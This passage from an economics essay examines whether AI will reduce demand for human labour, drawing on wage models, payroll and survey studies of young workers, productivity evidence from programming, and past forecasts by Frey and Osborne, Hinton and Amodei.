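where s is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital per worker. At the start s is about 61% and K is 4.6, so the wage is 1.40. If s rises to 80% while K stays the same, the wage falls to 0.62, because workers crowd into the few tasks left to them. Above about 82%, the formula no longer applies and the wage stays at 0.5.

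But if K doubles by the time s reaches 80%, the wage is 1.67, which is higher than at the start. Machine work is then so abundant that human work becomes scarce by comparison. Allen similarly explained that Engels' pause ended, and wages caught up, once Britain had accumulated enough capital to match its new technology. But if machines can do everything, no amount of capital helps workers. The wage is then 0.5 whatever K is, because an employer can replace any worker with a machine.

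Korinek and Suh don't say how likely each scenario is. They think there may be a hardest task because the human brain has finite computing ability, which seems plausible. They also find that AI could raise wages if it speeds up research as well as replacing workers. The lamplighter argument could therefore still be right, but their scenarios show that it depends on AI being unable to do some tasks, or on people choosing to keep some for humans.

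### Why might people still have work?

A common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in the work for which it gives up least, even if one is better at everything. Suppose a person drafts one contract an hour and a computer drafts 100 equally good ones. If the computer costs $5 an hour to rent, each of its contracts costs five cents, and no client will pay the person more than that. If computers are so scarce that an hour costs $5,000, the person can charge up to $50 a contract. So comparative advantage protects workers while computing is scarce, but not once computing is so cheap that their earnings won't cover their living costs. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) notes that someone could have made the same argument about horses a century ago, but eventually the marginal horse "was not worth its feed and care".

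A better reply is that jobs contain bottlenecks. If AI does 19 of a project's 20 steps and a person has to do the last one, that person limits how much the firm can produce, and the last step becomes more valuable. Albrecht adds that in work such as surgery and aviation, one error can cost more than automation saves, so customers will pay for human supervision. This reply fails if AI can do the last step too, or becomes so reliable that human supervisors cause more errors than they catch. It can also fail if bottlenecks remain but too many people compete for too little of that work, as in Korinek and Suh's example.

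Albrecht's evidence on this point is weaker than it looks. The industries that buy the most software pay workers 67% of the value they add, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. But industries that rely on office staff may buy more software because they have more people to use it.

Altman now puts most weight on the demand for human company. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had AI answer his messages for a while, then went back to answering some himself because he found people care about dealing with people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give theatre, sport, teaching and therapy as examples of this demand. In experiments that Albrecht cites, exclusivity raised an artwork's value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had.

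Korinek and Suh agree that such preferences could matter. If society keeps enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people, wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything. The amount of work kept for people matters, though. Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that labour accounts for at least 30% of the cost of the rest. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. Korinek and Suh start with workers receiving 66% of income, so if that share fell to 4.5%, output would have to grow almost fifteenfold to keep total pay the same.

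People's preferences may also change. Albrecht reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services for people's money and time. Someone might spend an evening on something AI has made instead of going to a concert, for example. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market has fallen from half to less than a fifth, largely because there are so many other drinks. OpenAI has also found that a small minority of users have become emotionally attached to ChatGPT, which is some evidence against Altman's claim that people "don't care very much about machines".

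Albrecht defines the horse outcome as demand for human labour falling to zero, which makes it easier to dismiss. Even horses had not met that definition in 1960, when three million were left. Workers could be in serious trouble long before demand for their labour reached zero.

### One trade or many at once

Whether people will have time to adjust depends partly on how fast trades change and partly on how many change at once. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could become typists or waitresses, because the dial telephone did not automate those jobs. An AI model that becomes able to answer customers' calls may also become able to write letters and keep accounts in the same year, so some of the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to could already be automated.

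Robots still lag behind software, so jobs in care, construction and restaurants may stay open longer. But an accountant who took one might earn much less, and if millions of office workers applied at once, wages in those jobs could fall for everyone.

### Which past cases does AI resemble?

Anyone who forecasts from history has to choose a comparison class, the group of past cases that AI supposedly belongs to, and that choice largely determines the forecast.

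If AI belongs with machines that took over one trade, such as the dial telephone, there are many past cases. New work usually appeared elsewhere, even if the people already in the trade suffered. If AI belongs with technologies that changed most of the economy, the obvious cases are steam, electricity and the computer. None caused permanent mass unemployment, but three cases are very few. Even if they were independent trials, the chance that the next such technology causes it could be as high as 63% (the upper 95% confidence limit, using the method behind the rule of three). If AI belongs with machines that replaced nearly everything a type of worker could do, the clearest case is the engines that replaced horses.

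Counting cases can't settle whether these histories apply to AI, because the classes of cases differ on the point in dispute, which is whether the machine can also do the work that displaced workers would move to next. It seems better to ask that directly. Electric street lamps ended the lamplighter's trade, but they couldn't do the other jobs he might take, such as electrician or tram driver. Current AI models can already do parts of many office jobs and are improving quickly, so they resemble the street lamp less each year. They do not yet replace people as broadly as engines replaced horses.

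The cases also show survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only from those who came through it. The economy-wide changes in the lamplighter argument all ended with new work, but they happened before machines could do much mental work, so they are weak evidence about what happens once machines can. Employment totals also don't show the harm to workers such as the handloom weavers.

### Nobody named the new jobs in advance

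Altman can fairly say that our failure to name future jobs doesn't show there will be none. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. Autor and colleagues note that in 1910 both were listed as "Inventor, aeroplane". The census index of occupations did not include "Airplane designer" until 1950. A forecaster in 1900 who tried to list every job people might move into would almost certainly have left it out.

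But someone in 1900 could also have said that the next job for horses was merely hard to imagine, and would have been wrong. Nobody could name the new work in advance for either displaced workers or horses, so our inability to name future jobs today is no evidence for or against them.

The new jobs that AI is already creating, such as evaluating AI models, could provide better evidence. If companies still hire people for this work once models can evaluate one another well, that will support the lamplighter argument, whereas giving the work to AI within a year or two will support Korinek and Suh's point about recombined tasks. The census index will be slow to show the outcome, because it lists a job only after enough people have it.

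## What has AI done to jobs so far, and how have the forecasts fared?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists have not found widespread job losses from AI in the United States, but they disagree about whether it has made it harder for young people to get their first office jobs.

Much of the evidence comes from three teams. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows young American workers through payroll records. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks which occupations Americans work in, and its researchers explain their approach in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares people in Denmark who use chatbots at work with people who don't.

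| Study | Data | Comparison | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payrolls covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace |
| Yale Budget Lab | National US figures, with an update in October 2026 | The mix of occupations now and after earlier technologies arrived | No clear link between AI and employment |
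| Humlum and Vestergaard | A survey of 25,000 workers linked to official records, to December 2024 | Workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not | No average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% |

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson's team uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is where the 19% comes from. On the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the paper came from a different calculation.)

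Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

The best evidence that AI contributed to this comes from how people use it. Anthropic's usage data distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment grew less in occupations where people handed over more tasks, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). It had no such association with working through tasks with Claude, and workers over 40 did slightly better where that was common. Interest rates or a poor school year would not obviously produce that pattern. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what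 AI caused.

### Was it interest rates?

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply in March 2022. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked that spring, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI only released a version of ChatGPT for large companies that August. Employers across the country are unlikely to have reorganised around a new and unreliable chatbot within months.

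They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups would stay the same size.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford team conceded part of this. Once they allow for each firm's overall growth or decline, the fall in employment among exposed young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024, so something besides AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. But they reject interest rates as the explanation for the rest. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and allowing for that sensitivity leaves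 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations at 18 percentage points. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and banks.

They add that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ageing effect takes years to finish. If employers permanently cut their hiring of 22-year-olds in 2022, the group aged 22 to 25 would keep shrinking until 2026, when the last people hired before the cut turned 26. Figures for 2027 will be a better test. But a cut caused by interest rates should have eased as rates came down.

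The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains some of the fall but not all of it. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The loss had erased the gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed ones.

Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halves to nine, and in a second sample of firms it is no longer statistically significant. This adjustment is right if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education, but it wrongly removes part of AI's effect if they are struggling because AI can do what colleges teach. The payroll records are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

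### Why the national figures look calmer

ADP's payroll records overrepresent larger firms and more exposed occupations. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, and the true figure could be zero. The payroll records show a gap of 13 points over a similar period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but in education, health and public administration the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may also have found work elsewhere, in which case the payroll records exaggerate the harm.

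Yale's researchers say their method would detect a large disruption to the job market but might miss a small one. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before the launch. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI barely changed. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

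The fall among young workers is small enough to miss in the total, so both teams can be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall among those workers is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or 0.6%, of all the jobs in the sample.

Unemployment figures can also miss graduates who are struggling to find the work they want. A graduate who wanted an office job and is waiting tables counts as employed, and one who has stopped looking doesn't count as unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) adds graduates who want a job but are not searching to the unemployment rate, though it still counts those waiting tables as employed. The adjustment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the adjusted rate in summer 2026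 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree.

Results also depend on the choice of exposure score. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a 2025 analysis in which the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tried five scores. Three showed no difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

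### What Denmark adds

Exposure scores don't measure whether an employer has adopted AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers, whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged them to. They then compared changes in pay, hours and hiring before and after chatbots arrived.

Denmark has the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not, which is hard to explain if chatbots were replacing junior staff. Workers did report changes in their tasks, which data on pay and hours would not show. About 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, and where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output.

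This is good evidence against a large early effect, but the data end in December 2024. They include only the first year in which the American decline is noticeable after accounting for changes at each firm, and they predate most of the agents that now write software. The comparison can also miss effects that spread between workplaces. A firm without AI might hire fewer juniors because a rival with AI has taken its customers, or because its managers expect to need fewer juniors soon.

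AI plausibly caused part of the American decline since 2024, particularly in office work at larger firms, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from those of other causes.

### The picture in late 2026

In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, McCrory's evidence was that unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because it conflicts with his own chief executive's warnings. But it relies heavily on unemployment, which does not capture graduates who take jobs that don't need a degree, such as waiting tables.

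A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, looked at hiring instead. It found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). That estimate assumes the trend would have continued. The gap is under 5%, so it would disappear if white-collar employment had been going to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway. It is harder to dismiss the direct count, which shows that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

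The Google economists based part of their argument on data up to August 2025, in which advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. The report has newer evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI heavily, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. The report's researchers still name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes of the missing jobs.

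The latest US jobs figures, published on 4 December, are weak. Gould notes in *A weakening labor market* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and added an average of only 47,000 a month over three months. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because people left the labour force. The figures don't show that AI caused the weakness. If the weakness turns into a recession, it will test Goldman Sachs's finding that employers tend to replace routine workers in downturns.

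### How 180% more code became 30% more releases

Everyday use of AI has advanced furthest in programming, so programming offers early evidence of how faster work on individual tasks translates into finished products.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Output per person had roughly doubled by the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and the changes became larger, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

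But reviewers had twice as many changes to check, and they increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, although some faults take longer to appear. The company also paid for AI tools without limits, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

That study counted code changes but didn't measure finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers using these tools started only about 50% more projects and put out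 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

Simple arithmetic shows how so much can disappear. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of the time it used to take, so the same team can put out 30% more. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could manage only 56% more. The shares are invented, but Demirer and colleagues reach a similar explanation from their data. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that when AI becomes 1% cheaper compared with people, firms shift the balance of effort towards AI by only about 0.25%. People are still hard to do without at several points in the process.

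This is reassuring for programmers in one way, since a forecast based only on the code would have predicted far more displacement. But across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total app use did not rise. If customers don't want much more software when it becomes cheaper to make, demand will not protect programmers' jobs as AI takes over more of the work. Apps are a small part of the software market, however, and the marketplaces exclude custom software, such as a payroll system that a company commissions for itself.

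### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 the Oxford University researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They had asked only which jobs computers might become able to do, over an unspecified period of perhaps a decade or two, but many people took the estimate as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

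Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a program to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using nine ratings of how much each job required skills that were hard to automate, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. They classed an occupation as high risk if the program gave it more than a 70% chance of being automatable. They did not estimate how many employers would buy the machines, how customers would respond to lower prices or how many new jobs would appear.

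Unemployment of 4% therefore doesn't refute them. Their ranking of occupations is easier to check, and parts of it look wrong. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable and developers of software applications only 4%. Restaurants still employ cooks, partly because cooks' wages are low and partly because robots remain clumsy in a crowded kitchen. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had written about 90% of code changes by spring 2026, according to the company's own labels. The ranking was therefore wrong about what machines would be able to do. Today's exposure scores also rest on judgements, which could prove just as wrong.

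### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, demand for radiologists has risen, and some American hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

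Hinton came closest to being right about what AI would be able to do. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours and help to draft reports. Brookings goes further and says that AI can already outperform doctors in radiology. A long list of products doesn't prove that AI does so on every kind of scan, but it has plainly become good at much of the work Hinton had in mind.

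His bigger mistakes were about what radiologists do and how much demand there would be for their work. A radiologist also compares the scan with the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, explains the result to other doctors and signs the report. An ageing population needs more scans. Adoption has also been slower than the technology would allow, because medicine is heavily regulated and somebody has to be liable for errors.

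If medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the backlogs would be longer. American radiologists spend about nine years in medical school and specialist training, so a student who started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2025, in the middle of a shortage.

### Amodei's forecast for office work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Nothing close to this had happened by May 2026, but the forecast runs until May 2030.

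Payroll records show that young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 3% a year since late 2022. To reach half of its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on, more than four times as fast. The comparison is rough because these are not exactly the jobs Amodei meant, and the decline may not be steady. Employers might do little until AI agents become reliable enough to take over whole jobs, then cut hiring quickly.

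One part of his forecast could also come true without the other. Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%, if young people found other work. Many seem to have found other work so far, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample has fallen by only about 2%.

Amodei's own account has changed. According to Lichtenberg, he said in May 2026 that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, and that part grows to fill their time. This resembles the argument about human bottlenecks in software. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. His predictions about AI's abilities have so far been more accurate than those of many sceptics, so if his jobs forecast fails, the most likely reasons on present evidence are slow adoption and the parts of jobs that AI does not automate.

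McCrory doesn't expect AI to have made unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. He and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei's forecast would still have almost three years to come true.
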